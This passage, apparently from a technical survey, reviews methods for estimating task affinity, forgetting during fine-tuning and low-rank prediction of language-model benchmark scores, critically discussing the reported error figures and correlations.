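affinity of j for i = average performance on i over random sets that contain both i and j

With 100 tasks and 2,000 random sets of ten, the estimates were within 2.7 percent of the values from real training and took about a thirtieth of the computation. For 500 tasks, estimating all the pairs took 112 hours on a GPU, compared with more than 8,000 hours for training on them.

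The 2.7 percent error makes the predictions look more accurate than they are. Like the earlier error figures for this method, it compares squared values, so the typical error is about 16 percent of a typical value. The values are also performance levels rather than changes in performance. If the true scores for three pairs are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, predicting 0.8 for all three gives an error of only 1 percent by this measure but doesn't show which pair is best.

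Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later applied the idea to larger language models in *Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets*, fine-tuning Llama models on ten datasets with adapters. Adapters change the model so little (less than 0.2 percent on average) that the method can estimate performance from the original model's gradients and skip the first step of training on all the tasks. The estimated accuracies for sets of three datasets were within 5 percent of the real ones and took about a hundredth of the computation of fine-tuning. However, the correlation between estimated and real performance reached only 0.6, so the estimates accounted for at most about a third of the variation between sets.

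The estimates were still useful for grouping. Li and colleagues sorted the ten datasets into three groups, trained an adapter for each, added a fourth to correct remaining errors, and combined their outputs. Average accuracy was 88.6 percent, compared with 78.6 percent for a single adapter trained on all ten datasets. Part of this gain could come from having four adapters. Groups chosen by the lookahead method of Fifty and colleagues reached 88.1 percent but required about nine times as much computation.

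The same experiments show that interference depends on how the model is fine-tuned. When all the model's parameters could change, 20 of the 45 pairs of datasets did worse together than apart. The number rose to 27 with LoRA, a common type of adapter, and to 33 with LoRA on a compressed version of the model. A matrix measured with one of these methods could therefore have the wrong sign in many cells when applied to another method.

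### Affinity scores against actual results

Two studies compared several affinity scores with actual joint training, and neither found the scores very accurate. *It's a Match!* (Azorin, Gallo and colleagues, 2023) tested six scores on pairs of *Taskonomy* tasks. One score was the distance between the two tasks in *Taskonomy*'s tree of similar tasks. Some compared what separately trained networks had learned, and others, including a form of the lookahead score, compared how the tasks' gradients behaved during joint training. A new score, label injection, measured how much a network improved at task A when it was given the answers to task B as extra input. For example, knowing whether a handwritten digit is even makes the digit easier to recognize.

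Azorin and colleagues asked whether each score could predict the size of the gain, rank the possible partners, or at least identify the best one. They computed the correlations separately for every target, so a score couldn't look good just because it was higher for targets that gain from any partner. They concluded that the scores don't correlate well with real gains, although some were more informative than others.

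Ayman, Mukhopadhyay and Laszka ran a similar comparison in *Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning* (2026), using four datasets with seven to ten tasks each. The table gives the correlation between each score and the measured gains for pairs of tasks. The score from ETAP, their own method, approximates the lookahead score using gradients that training already computes.

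| Dataset | Lookahead | Grad-TAG | ETAP's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face attributes | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| Transformer temperature | 0.43 | −0.27 | 0.47 |
| Molecule binding | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Bus ridership | 0.10 | −0.22 | 0.36 |

The face attributes are the same nine for which Fifty and colleagues reported 0.93. The two figures are compatible because 0.16 describes how well the scores predict pair effects, while 0.93 describes the gains from the partners the method picked. The results for Grad-TAG conflict more clearly with its reported accuracy. A likely reason is that an estimate can be close to a task's performance level and still miss the small changes that different partners cause. The comparison also used Grad-TAG's averages over larger random sets to predict pair effects, which those averages don't quite measure.

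ETAP adds a learned correction to its scores. After training on all the tasks once, Ayman and colleagues train on five or ten more groups and measure the real gains. They fit a curve that converts a group's average affinity into a gain, and then a regression that predicts the remaining error from the list of tasks in the group:

predicted gain = curve(average affinity) + sum of corrections for the tasks present

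With ten measured groups, the correlation between predicted and actual gains in new groups was 0.45 for face attributes, 0.84 for transformer temperature, 0.50 for molecules and 0.74 for bus ridership. The correction helped most for face attributes and molecules, where the curve alone reached 0.31 and 0.36. Like the surrogate from 2023, the correction adds a fixed amount for each task, so it can't account for effects specific to one combination of tasks, although Ayman and colleagues say that it captures higher-order interactions.

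ETAP also did better than that surrogate when both used the same measured groups. For transformer temperature, ETAP's correlation was 0.64 and the surrogate's was 0.35, while their F1 scores for telling help from harm were 0.31 and 0.18. Both F1 scores are far below the 0.8 reported for the surrogate on other data. The seven tasks had only 21 measured groups, about three per task instead of eight, so the surrogate may have had too little to learn from.

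Better predictions led to only slightly better task groups. When Ayman and colleagues divided the face attributes among four networks, the total error was 49.4 with ETAP and 49.9 with the lookahead score. The best possible division gave 48.4.

### How the amount of data changes the sign

All these methods treat the effect of one task on another as a fixed number for a given model and training recipe. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise High-Dimensional Asymptotics for Quantifying Heterogeneous Transfers*, show that the effect can switch from helpful to harmful when only the amount of data changes. They analyze linear regression with two tasks, each with its own p true coefficients, and fit a single set of coefficients to the data from both. They use random matrix theory, which describes how large tables of random numbers behave on average.

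Adding source data has two effects on the target. It reduces the error caused by noise, because there are more examples, and it pulls the fitted coefficients towards the source's. Let d² be the squared distance between the two tasks' coefficients, n₂ the number of target examples and σ² the variance of the noise. When the inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1, there are three cases:

- If d² is at most σ²p ÷ (n₂ − p), any amount of source data helps.
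- If d² is between that and σ²n₂ ÷ (n₂ − p), source data helps up to a certain amount and hurts beyond it.
- If d² is larger still, any amount hurts.

The first limit is the error on the target when the model trains on the target alone. With unlimited source data, the model would learn the source's coefficients exactly, and its error on the target would be d². If d² is below this limit, smaller amounts of source data help too.

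One of their examples has 100 coefficients, 300 target examples and a noise variance of 0.25, which puts the limits at 0.125 and 0.375. The table gives the target's expected error, not counting noise that no model could predict, for three values of d²:

| d² | No source data | 100 source examples | 300 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.096 | 0.080 | 0.081 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.115 | 0.125 | 0.172 |
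| 0.40 | 0.125 | 0.133 | 0.170 | 0.263 |

In the middle row, the same source helps with 100 examples, makes no difference with 300 and hurts with 1,000. Yang and colleagues show that when the tasks differ a lot, using only part of the source data gives the best error rate any method can guarantee.

In the linear model, the limits rise as target data becomes scarcer, so sharing should help more often. Neural networks don't always follow this pattern. When Standley and colleagues cut the data for all their tasks to 5 percent, the number of positive pair effects fell from 12 of 20 to 8. Both results imply, though, that an entry in a transfer matrix depends on how much data each task had. A task trained on 1,000 examples and the same task trained on 100,000 are different sources and need separate rows, unless the model includes the amount of data as side information.

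## Predicting what a model forgets when it is fine-tuned

Fine-tuning a model on a new task can make it worse at text it had already learned. This is negative transfer to the model's own earlier training examples. There are far too many of these to check after every run, so it would help to check a few and predict the rest. Jin and Ren ran the most direct test of matrix completion for this purpose. Their study first appeared in 2024 as *Demystifying Forgetting in Language Model Fine-Tuning with Statistical Analysis of Example Associations*, and a much extended version appeared at NeurIPS in 2025.

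### The matrix of new tasks and old passages

The largest matrix comes from OLMo-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters whose developers published its pretraining text. Jin and Ren sampled 141,876 passages of 2,048 tokens from that text. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each of 85 tasks. Of these, 66 came from FLAN, a collection of standard language tasks such as translation and question answering, and 19 came from Tulu and Dolly, two collections of instructions with model answers. Each run updated all the parameters for 1,000 steps. The entry for a task and a passage is

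rise in log-perplexity = average over the passage's tokens of [log-probability before − log-probability after]

An entry of 0.05 means that perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the passage, rose by about 5 percent. Jin and Ren built similar matrices for OLMo-1B, OLMo 2 and two older model families, MPT and Pythia. For OLMo-7B-Instruct, the columns were 10,718 of the examples used to train it to follow instructions.

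They could do only one run per task, but the noise seems small. When they repeated some runs with a different random seed, the correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.94.

Log-perplexity measures only part of what people mean by forgetting. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) pretrained small models on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that never use some of its rules. The models soon stopped using those rules in their own output, but it took much more fine-tuning before they lost the ability to interpret the rules in a given text and use them to predict what came next. Measuring log-perplexity on an old passage is closer to testing this ability to interpret and predict. A low entry in Jin and Ren's matrix therefore doesn't guarantee that the model still writes as it did before fine-tuning.

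### How well a few factors fit

Three factors explained more than 69 percent of the variance for the OLMo models and more than 88 percent for Pythia and MPT. In a table of random numbers with 85 rows and the same number of columns, three factors would explain about 4 percent. The matrix is therefore much closer to low rank than a random table is, which wasn't true of the small table from Krishna and colleagues.

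However, these percentages include everything the additive baseline could explain. The first version of the study, which used LoRA adapters instead of updating all the parameters, reports the two separately:

| Model of the matrix | OLMo-7B | OLMo-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Passage's general level only | 27% | 8% |
| Task's general level only | 34% | 58% |
| Both (additive baseline) | 61% | 66% |
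| One latent factor | 65% | 74% |

A single-factor model gives each task a strength and each passage a fragility, and predicts forgetting as their product. It has about as many free parameters as the additive model but fits better, because some passages hardly change whatever the model learns, and it can represent these with a fragility of zero. The additive model predicts that a more disruptive task will damage every passage by the same extra amount. Still, the single factor explains only about a tenth of what the additive model leaves unexplained for OLMo-7B, and about a quarter for OLMo-7B-Instruct.

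Further factors describe narrower groups. For OLMo-7B-Instruct, the second factor mostly reflects tasks from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Learning these tasks causes a lot of forgetting, but many old examples are unaffected. The model forgets almost nothing from two groups of old examples except after learning TruthfulQA tasks.

Jin and Ren don't have a theory of why the matrix is close to low rank, but *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank* (2026) offers a partial one. It derives the directions in which training on task B can move a model's predictions on task A, and finds that between one and six directions account for 50 to 90 percent of the forgetting. The derivation is exact only when training is limited to a final linear layer. It also covers only one pair of tasks at a time, so it doesn't establish that the whole transfer matrix has low rank.

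### More capable models need more factors

The gap between 69 and 88 percent fits a pattern Jin and Ren noticed across model families. The newer and more capable models, OLMo and OLMo 2, need more factors than Pythia and MPT for the same quality of fit.

To look for a cause, Jin and Ren ran a small experiment on images of handwritten digits. They trained networks on digits rotated by 0 to 90 degrees, then fine-tuned them on one new rotation at a time. One factor explained more than 80 percent of the variance in forgetting when the new rotations were outside the original range, but only about 50 percent when they were inside it. Jin and Ren suggest that forgetting is more complicated when a model has already learned a lot about the new tasks. Forgetting in deeper networks also took more factors to explain, even with the same training data.

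Another possible explanation is the amount of forgetting. The networks also forgot more on average when the rotations were outside the range, and widespread damage may be easier to summarize with one factor than small, scattered changes. The same could be true of the language models. Jin and Ren chose the learning rate by testing OLMo-7B, so it may have suited MPT and Pythia less well and caused more widespread damage in them. The families also differ in their pretraining text and in how many passages Jin and Ren sampled.

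If capability is the cause, completion will get harder as models improve. The newest family in the comparison dates from 2024, and nobody has published a matrix of this kind for a current frontier model.

### Predicting from thirty measurements

Jin and Ren tested their predictions by holding out whole tasks. After fine-tuning on a held-out task, they measured forgetting on 30 randomly chosen passages and used the other tasks' rows to predict it for the rest. They repeated this with ten random sets of 30 seed passages. Each set is about 0.02 percent of OLMo-7B's row.

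For OLMo-7B, the predictors are trained on FLAN tasks, and the in-domain test uses 20 other FLAN tasks that were held out. The out-of-domain test uses tasks from other collections. The table gives the typical error in hundredths of log-perplexity, so an error of 3 means the predicted perplexity is off by about 3 percent.

| Test and method | OLMo-1B | OLMo-7B | MPT-7B | OLMo-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
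| *In domain* | | | | |
| Additive baseline | 2.81 | 7.40 | 13.33 | 15.57 |
| Nearest neighbors | 2.79 | 7.33 | 12.80 | 14.30 |
| Factorization | 2.80 | 7.14 | 10.41 | 13.74 |
| Text embeddings | 2.81 | 7.44 | 13.86 | 13.94 |
| *Out of domain* | | | | |
| Additive baseline | 2.81 | 5.83 | 10.02 | 38.90 |
| Nearest neighbors | 2.84 | 5.83 | 7.71 | 38.77 |
| Factorization | 2.82 | 5.76 | 7.03 | 40.47 |
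| Text embeddings | 3.53 | 6.16 | 10.59 | 41.22 |

Factorization helps most for MPT, where it cuts the additive baseline's error by 22 percent in domain and 30 percent out of domain. It cuts the error by 12 percent in domain for OLMo-7B-Instruct, by 4 percent in domain and 1 percent out of domain for OLMo-7B, and by almost nothing for OLMo-1B. MPT is also the family whose matrix is closest to low rank, and it is one of the older families.

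A model that fits well can still predict poorly because the new task's scores must be estimated from only 30 noisy seeds. In ordinary regression, estimating k numbers from n measurements adds roughly k/n to the squared error. The additive baseline estimates one number for a new task, which adds about 3 percent. The factorization estimates five, which would add about 17 percent without a penalty to shrink the scores. The extra factors have to explain at least that much to be worth including.

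Using more than three factors made little difference. For OLMo-7B in domain, the error was 7.31 with one factor, 7.17 with three and between 7.12 and 7.14 with five to ten. Out of domain, a single factor did worse than the additive baseline (6.09 against 5.83).

The out-of-domain result for OLMo-7B-Instruct is the most worrying for predicting unexpected forgetting. On the new tasks, which include TruthfulQA, every method's error is about 0.4, or almost 50 percent in perplexity, and factorization does worse than the additive baseline. If no earlier task made the model forget a certain group of examples, the earlier rows can't show that those examples belong together. A seed example from the group can reveal unusual forgetting, but the matrix can't be used to identify the other examples affected.

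The text-embedding method passes embeddings of the new task and the old passage through two trained layers and takes their inner product. The comparison with the other methods puts it at a disadvantage, because it uses no seeds and so has to solve the harder cold-start problem. In domain, it still matches the additive baseline for OLMo-1B and beats it for OLMo-7B-Instruct. Jin and Ren don't report the simplest cold-start prediction, each passage's average forgetting over earlier tasks, so it isn't clear how much the text contributed.

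Text adds some predictive information to the matrix. Jin and Ren trained the embedding method to predict the errors left by the better of factorization and the additive baseline, and the combination beat both in seven of the eight columns of results. The exception was again OLMo-7B-Instruct out of domain. The improvements were small, for example from 7.14 to 7.09 for OLMo-7B in domain.

### Why similar text and gradients don't predict forgetting

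Jin and Ren found little correlation between how much a model forgets a passage and how far the passage resembles or contradicts the new task. They measured similarity by shared words and by several kinds of embeddings. They also tried two gradient measures, one that multiplies the passage's gradient by the task's gradient and one that multiplies it by the change in the weights after fine-tuning. The correlations with forgetting were all below 0.1.

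For text, similarity probably predicts forgetting poorly partly because it doesn't measure how disruptive a task is or how fragile a passage is, and forgetting depends heavily on both. When Jin and Ren fine-tuned on data deliberately corrupted by flipping or shuffling, the forgetting still correlated strongly and positively with the average over ordinary tasks, so much of it has little to do with what the new task teaches. Similarity can also accompany either more or less forgetting, since a new document on the same subject may contradict an old one or repeat it.

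Gradients have a sign and a size, so they should do better. Part of the problem may be numerical, because Jin and Ren projected the gradients onto fewer, random dimensions to save storage. With 10,000 dimensions, this would add an error of about 0.01 to the cosine between two gradients, which could hide the true value if they are nearly orthogonal.

The length of the run is probably a bigger problem, because the first-order formula describes only small changes. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) tested how far first-order predictions can be trusted, using models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For each of 64 facts a model should keep, they tracked the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the most probable wrong one. A fact counts as forgotten when its margin falls below zero. During fine-tuning, they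 made small changes to the weights and measured the effect on every margin. A linear model built from these measurements predicted the effects of new small changes with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998.

Yet all five of their preregistered forecasts of forgetting, which were based on this linear model, failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a change in the weights about 18 times larger than any on which they had checked the linear model. The choice of optimizer matters too. With Adam, which is standard for language models, effects stopped being proportional to the size of the nudge after about ten steps, while Jin and Ren's runs lasted 1,000 steps.

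Su and Zhang could still give guarantees for some facts. Let a be the smallest distance between a fact's margin and a boundary just above zero during a reference run, and let R measure how much the linear model's coefficients change along the way. In the linear model, the chance that a new run with the same data in another order pushes the fact over the boundary is at most

exp(−(a − R)² ÷ (2(V + c(a − R)/3)))

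where V is the variance that the order of the data adds to the margin and c is the largest effect one step can have. Suppose a is 1, and V and c are both 0.05. With R at 0.2 the limit is under 1 percent, and with R at 0.6 it is 24 percent. If R is as large as a, the formula gives no guarantee.

Su and Zhang then tested the limit on real runs. It held in all 112 combinations of model, data, learning rate and seed. When they left out R, it failed in 14 of them, always on facts whose R was at least as large as a. Most of the tests lasted only 40 steps, however. The method also needs a complete run on the new task first, plus many partial reruns, so it can be used to predict which facts are safe if someone repeats a run, but not what a new task will do before anyone has trained on it.

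### Forecasting one correction at a time

Jin and Ren (2024), in *What Will My Model Forget?*, took questions that a model answered wrongly, fine-tuned the model on one question at a time, and checked which of up to 3,600 old examples it now got wrong. It usually forgot between 1 and 10 percent of them.

Forgetting could look arbitrary. Correcting the answer that Google's FLAN-T5 gave to a question about research methods in public relations made the model stop recognizing that two questions about losing weight quickly were duplicates. The cause was visible in the logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. On the corrected question, the scores for "not" and "duplicates" fell by 3.38 and 3.78, which didn't matter because both words were very unlikely answers there. About a tenth of this change carried over to the old question. There, "duplicates" fell from −2.23 to −2.63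 and "not" fell from −2.30 to −2.56, which put "not" ahead.

One forecasting method predicted how much of each logit change would carry over. It worked on BART0, a model with 400 million parameters, but not on FLAN-T5. A second method worked better:

probability of forgetting = σ(hᵢ · hⱼ + bⱼ)

Here σ is the logistic curve, hᵢ and hⱼ are lists of numbers that a trained language model computes from new example i and old example j, and bⱼ is the log-odds that earlier corrections made the model forget example j. This is a low-rank model with a column offset, except that the scores come from text, so it needs no seeds and can forecast forgetting before the correction.

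The baseline simply predicts that the model will forget whatever it has often forgotten before. The table compares F1 scores on new corrections:

| Model and fine-tuning method | Often forgotten before | Text-based forecast |
|---|---|---|
| BART0, all parameters | 55.8 | 67.2 |
| FLAN-T5 780M, all parameters | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| FLAN-T5 780M, LoRA | 43.9 | 48.7 |
| FLAN-T5 3B, LoRA | 41.4 | 43.0 |

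The forecast is better in every row, but by less than two points for the largest model. On BART0, the team also tested corrections from tasks that the forecaster hadn't seen. The forecast scored 50 and the baseline 46, but the forecast fell to 35 without the offset bⱼ. Most of its accuracy on unseen tasks therefore came from bⱼ, which reflects how easily each old example is forgotten.

### Replaying what the model is about to forget

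Replay means mixing old examples into the new training data. Forecasts could make it more efficient by picking the examples most at risk. In the 2024 study, Jin and Ren corrected a series of errors and measured the percentage by which accuracy on the old examples fell:

| Old examples replayed | BART0, all parameters | FLAN-T5 780M, all parameters | FLAN-T5 780M, LoRA | FLAN-T5 3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
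| None | 9.3 | 3.3 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| Random | 5.8 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| Often forgotten before | 4.6 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Forecast to be forgotten | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Actually forgotten | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.03 |

Using the forecasts to choose which examples to replay removed most of the forgetting that remained after random replay, except in the second column, where the frequency baseline did about as well. These figures measure forgetting on the same pool of examples that the model replayed, which makes the test easier, but Jin and Ren report the same trends on separate validation data.

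The later study tested only passages that the model never replayed. Every 32 steps, it trained on eight old passages, drawn with probability proportional to

exp(predicted forgetting ÷ 0.1)

so a passage with a predicted rise of 0.2 was 2.7 times as likely to appear as one with a rise of 0.1. Getting the seed entries takes some training first. The offline version fine-tunes once without replay, measures the 30 seeds, and then starts again with targeted replay, which doubles the cost of training. The online version replays random passages for the first 10 percent of the run, measures the seeds, and targets the rest.

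Offline replay guided by factorization reduced forgetting significantly more than random replay in most of the settings, and the online version did so in three. Choosing passages by gradient similarity was no better than choosing them at random.

The size of the benefit is clearest in the first version of the study. Without replay, OLMo-7B's average log-perplexity on old text was 2.3092 after fine-tuning. Random replay lowered it to 2.2747, replay guided by nearest-neighbor predictions to 2.2730, and replay guided by the true amounts of forgetting to 2.2711. Random replay thus achieved about 90 percent of the reduction possible with perfect predictions, and the extra gain from nearest-neighbor predictions wasn't statistically significant. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) also found that replaying pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting, in both base and instruction-tuned models.

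Targeted replay made no significant difference on ordinary benchmarks. OLMo-7B answered 88.6 percent of the science questions in SciQ correctly before fine-tuning on Dolly's tasks and 84.1 percent afterwards. It scored 84.8 percent with random replay and 85.1 percent with targeted replay.

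## What the matrix of models and benchmark scores shows

The best-tested low-rank predictions for language models come from tables of benchmark scores. Each row is a finished model, each column is a benchmark (a standard test), and each entry is the model's score on that test. These tables look like transfer matrices, but a transfer matrix records how training on one task changes performance on another. If two columns in a score table rise and fall together, models that are good at one test tend to be good at the other, but this doesn't show that training on one task improves the other.

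In this invented example, the first three rows are finished models of different sizes. The last two are the medium model after further training on a single task.

| | Chess puzzles | French translation |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 30 | 40 |
| Medium model | 50 | 60 |
| Large model | 70 | 80 |
| *Medium model, trained on chess* | 60 | 60 |
| *Medium model, trained on French* | 50 | 70 |

Scores on the two benchmarks correlate perfectly across the three finished models, because larger models do better at both. After subtracting each column's average, one factor explains all the remaining variation. Yet neither task transfers to the other. Training on chess adds 10 points in chess and none in French, while training on French adds 10 points in French and none in chess. The transfer matrix is therefore 10 times the identity matrix, and matrix completion can't recover missing entries in it.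 The chess-trained model scores 60 in chess, so a prediction based on the finished models would put its French score at 70, which is 10 points too high.

### Two factors in published scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected scores from developers' release posts, technical reports and public leaderboards up to May 2026. The raw table had 188 models and 316 benchmarks, with 7.6 percent of its cells filled. They merged near-duplicates, then kept models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least 8. This left 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 2,604 scores filling 23.3 percent of the cells.

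To test the rank of this matrix, they hid some of the scores and predicted them with a version of Soft-Impute that keeps a fixed number of factors. Two factors gave the lowest error. To check that the method wasn't just relying on scores from closely related models, they then removed the 17 newest models and predicted the rest of each one's scores from the older models and two thirds of its own scores. Two factors still did best on the logit scale, while one, two and three factors did about equally well on the raw scale.

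Second, they looked at blocks of the matrix with no missing scores, ranging from 42 models on 4 benchmarks to 6 models on 13. After subtracting column averages, one factor explained 78 to 90 percent of the variance in these blocks and two explained 91 to 98 percent. Two factors would explain roughly 60 percent in random tables this small, so the structure is real. But the blocks contain only the most popular benchmarks. Subtracting column averages also leaves each model's general strength in the data, so the additive baseline could represent much of the first factor too.

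### How close the predictions come

BenchPress, Zeng and Papailiopoulos's predictor, converts percentage scores to log-odds and rescales each column to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It then uses alternating least squares to fit two factors on top of the offsets. Because the columns are rescaled, only the models' offsets matter, so the predictor has up to three patterns: a general level for each model and the two factors.

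When half of each model's scores were hidden as a test, the median error was 4.6 points. The table compares several methods by their median error as a percentage of the true score. All except GPT-5.5 work on the logit scale.

| Prediction | Median error |
|---|---|
| Benchmark's average | 15.6% |
| Benchmark's average and model's general level | 11.8% |
| Two factors without offsets (Soft-Impute) | 8.5% |
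| GPT-5.5, names hidden | 7.9% |
| BenchPress | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.5, names shown | 5.9% |

BenchPress clearly beats the simple additive baseline in the second row. Part of its lead may come from the baseline's use of plain averages, which gaps in the table can distort, as an earlier example showed. The comparison doesn't include a least-squares additive fit.

GPT-5.5 based its predictions on the known scores of the target model and five similar models. It did about as well as BenchPress when the names of the models and tests were hidden, and much better when they were shown. The improvement could have come from useful background information about the models and tests, or from memorized published scores.

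The median error of 4.6 points is close to the precision of the scores, since different testing software can move a model's score on the same benchmark by more than five points. But the median doesn't show how large the larger errors are. The predictor's intervals had to be about 27 points wide to contain 90 percent of the true scores.

The method also had a lower median error than predicting each benchmark's median on two other collections. On 83 models from HELM, a public leaderboard, the median errors were 2.9 and 4.1 points, respectively. On Every Eval Ever, a much larger collection, they were 2.9 and 7.0. Neither test included an additive baseline.

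### Five tests in place of a hundred

If a few factors explain most scores, a few tests should be enough to place a new model. Zeng and Papailiopoulos searched for the best set by adding one benchmark at a time, each time choosing the one that reduced the error most. The first five were:

- GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions
- Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions from many fields
- Codeforces, a rating from programming contests
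- MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions on academic subjects
- ARC-AGI-1, abstract visual puzzles

When only these five scores were known for a model, the median error across all its scores was 3.9 points. Five cheaper benchmarks gave 4.55. Trying all 53,130 possible sets of five from a list of 25 cheap benchmarks lowered this only to 4.47, so the step-by-step search had found a set almost as good as the best one. However, the search chose the five benchmarks and measured their error using the same scores, and it counted the five known scores as predictions with no error. Both make the set look better than it would on new models.

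A stricter test used 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and GPT-5.1 in November. BenchPress predicted each model's remaining scores using only a few of its scores, chosen at random, and the scores of models released earlier. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

These figures also count the revealed scores as errors of zero. The typical model in the test had 34 scores, so revealing ten sets 29 percent of its errors to zero, and the reported median is about the 30th percentile of the real prediction errors. The effect is clearest for Grok 3 Beta, which had 21 scores. Revealing ten leaves at most 11 real predictions, and the reported error of 0.5 points is roughly the smallest of their errors. Some of the improvement from five revealed scores to ten therefore comes from counting more zeros. The distortion is negligible with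 one revealed score and moderate with five, so most of the fall from 9.2 to 4.8 is real.

Approximate scores are often good enough to compare models. When two models' true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, the completed table ranked them correctly 92 percent of the time. In many of these pairs, however, one of the two scores was already known.

### What the factors stand for

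As Zeng and Papailiopoulos recount, earlier researchers had found a few general factors in language models' scores. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues analyzed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks and identified three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modeling. A year later, Ilić and Gignac found that one factor explained 85 percent of the variance in the scores of 591 models on 12 benchmarks. They compared it to *g*, the general factor in human intelligence tests. In 2025, Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI described benchmark scores as general capability plus a smaller factor related to the company that made the model.

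The first factor in BenchPress also looks like general capability. Every benchmark has a positive weight on it, and ranking models by this factor closely matches ranking them by average performance (rank correlation 0.89). We would expect this from a collection that includes both GPT-5.5 and models with a billion parameters. Developers of stronger models generally use more computation and better data, so scores on unrelated tests rise together.

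The second factor is harder to interpret. It has coding and long-document tests at one end, and competition math and web research at the other. Zeng and Papailiopoulos call it a difference between domains, and cite a finding that it can reflect how much a model was trained on the kind of task being tested. The age of the benchmarks could also play a part, since the math end includes two contests from 2026, while the coding end includes several older benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos computed both factors from the completed matrix, in which more than three quarters of the entries are predictions from a two-factor model.

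A study of AI agents also found a low-rank matrix, but with a different second factor. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, most of which require a model to use tools over many steps. Each model ran in both a shared harness, Terminus-2, and one made by its own developer. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions. The result was a complete matrix with 16 rows, one for each pairing of model and harness.

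In the eight Terminus-2 rows alone, one factor explained 74 percent of the variance and two explained 82 percent. Across all 16 rows, the first factor explained 67 percent, and the second explained 10 percent and separated the two kinds of harness without overlap. The second factor therefore reflected the choice of which rows to include. Varying the language of the instructions instead might have produced a language factor.

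Shi and colleagues also hid half of each row and predicted it from the rest. The median error was 11.7 points when they used each benchmark's average as the prediction, 6.9 with two factors, and 6.3 when they combined the factors with regressions on similar benchmarks. This test was easier than the one for BenchPress in one respect, because each model has two rows, one per harness, and for about half the hidden scores the same model's result in the other harness was still visible. Zeng and Papailiopoulos had merged such near-duplicates so that they wouldn't make prediction too easy.

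### Where the predictions fail

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested 16 possible reasons for large prediction errors and found evidence for eight. Benchmarks are harder to predict when models' scores on them vary widely, when few models have taken them, and when no other benchmark correlates closely with them. Models are harder to predict when they have lower scores, don't reason at length before answering, have few known results, or lack a similar model in the table. Predictions for new models also get worse when the other models in the table are old.

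Removing all the other benchmarks on the same subject did not significantly change BenchPress's accuracy, and neither did removing all the other models from the same developer. Its accuracy on a benchmark's hidden scores was also not significantly related to how well two factors fitted the benchmark's known scores.

A high correlation between two benchmarks can be misleading when few models have scores on both. The typical benchmark has a correlation of 0.97 with its best match, but some of these correlations come from only five models. If a benchmark were compared with 100 unrelated ones over five models, about one would have a correlation above 0.95 by chance. Zeng and Papailiopoulos give the example of GDPval, a test of professional work, and WideSearch, a test of collecting information from the web. Their correlation of 0.99 is based on five frontier models that differ mainly in general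 strength, so it isn't evidence of a special link between the tests.

The benchmark with the weakest match was a set of safety tests, which had a correlation of 0.62 with its nearest neighbor, a coding test. In the agent study, however, the safety benchmark StrongReject was among the easiest to predict, with a median error of only 3 points. StrongReject measures how often a model refuses harmful requests, including disguised ones. The average score was 92 percent, so even guessing the same score for every model may have come close. StrongReject was also one of 12 benchmarks that Shi and colleagues identified as relatively independent of one another. A small error on a safety test can mean that the models hardly differ on it, in which case the prediction is little help in judging a model that behaves unusually.

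The hardest agent benchmarks to predict were specialized. The median error was 22 points on ResearchCodeBench, which tests whether models can implement methods from research papers, and 20 points on a test of financial analysis.

BenchPress gives each prediction a reliability score meant to flag such cases. A small neural network, trained on other hidden scores, estimates the likely size of the error. It uses the disagreement among 15 predictors and the amount of support in the table, such as the number of known scores and the closeness of the nearest neighbors. The median error was 1.8 points for the 20% of predictions rated most reliable and 3.1 points for the top 60%. The ratings are useful for deciding which tests to skip. However, the hidden scores used for training were chosen at random from known models, so the ratings could be too optimistic for a model unlike any in the table.

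### Models better than any seen before

Most people who test a new model want to know whether it can do things that earlier models couldn't. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) examined this case in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, using 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. Their matrices are finer than BenchPress's because each column is a single question. Each method received a new model's answers to 50 questions from a benchmark and earlier models' answers to all the questions, then predicted the new model's overall score.

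In the easier setting, they divided the models at random. In the harder one, the methods learned from the weaker half of the models and predicted the best 30 percent. The table gives the average error in percentage points for four of the methods:

| Method | Random split | Better models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 50 random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on 50 random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 |
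| Low-rank completion | 3.7 | 14.9 |
| Average with a learned correction | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Low-rank completion was more accurate than the plain average when the new models resembled the old ones. When the new models were better, its error was more than three times the plain average's. Even with 200 questions, completion was off by 9.3 points for better models, compared with 2.0 for the plain average. The regression failed in the same way. It is fitted to how weaker models' answers to the 50 questions relate to their overall scores, and that relation need not hold for better models.

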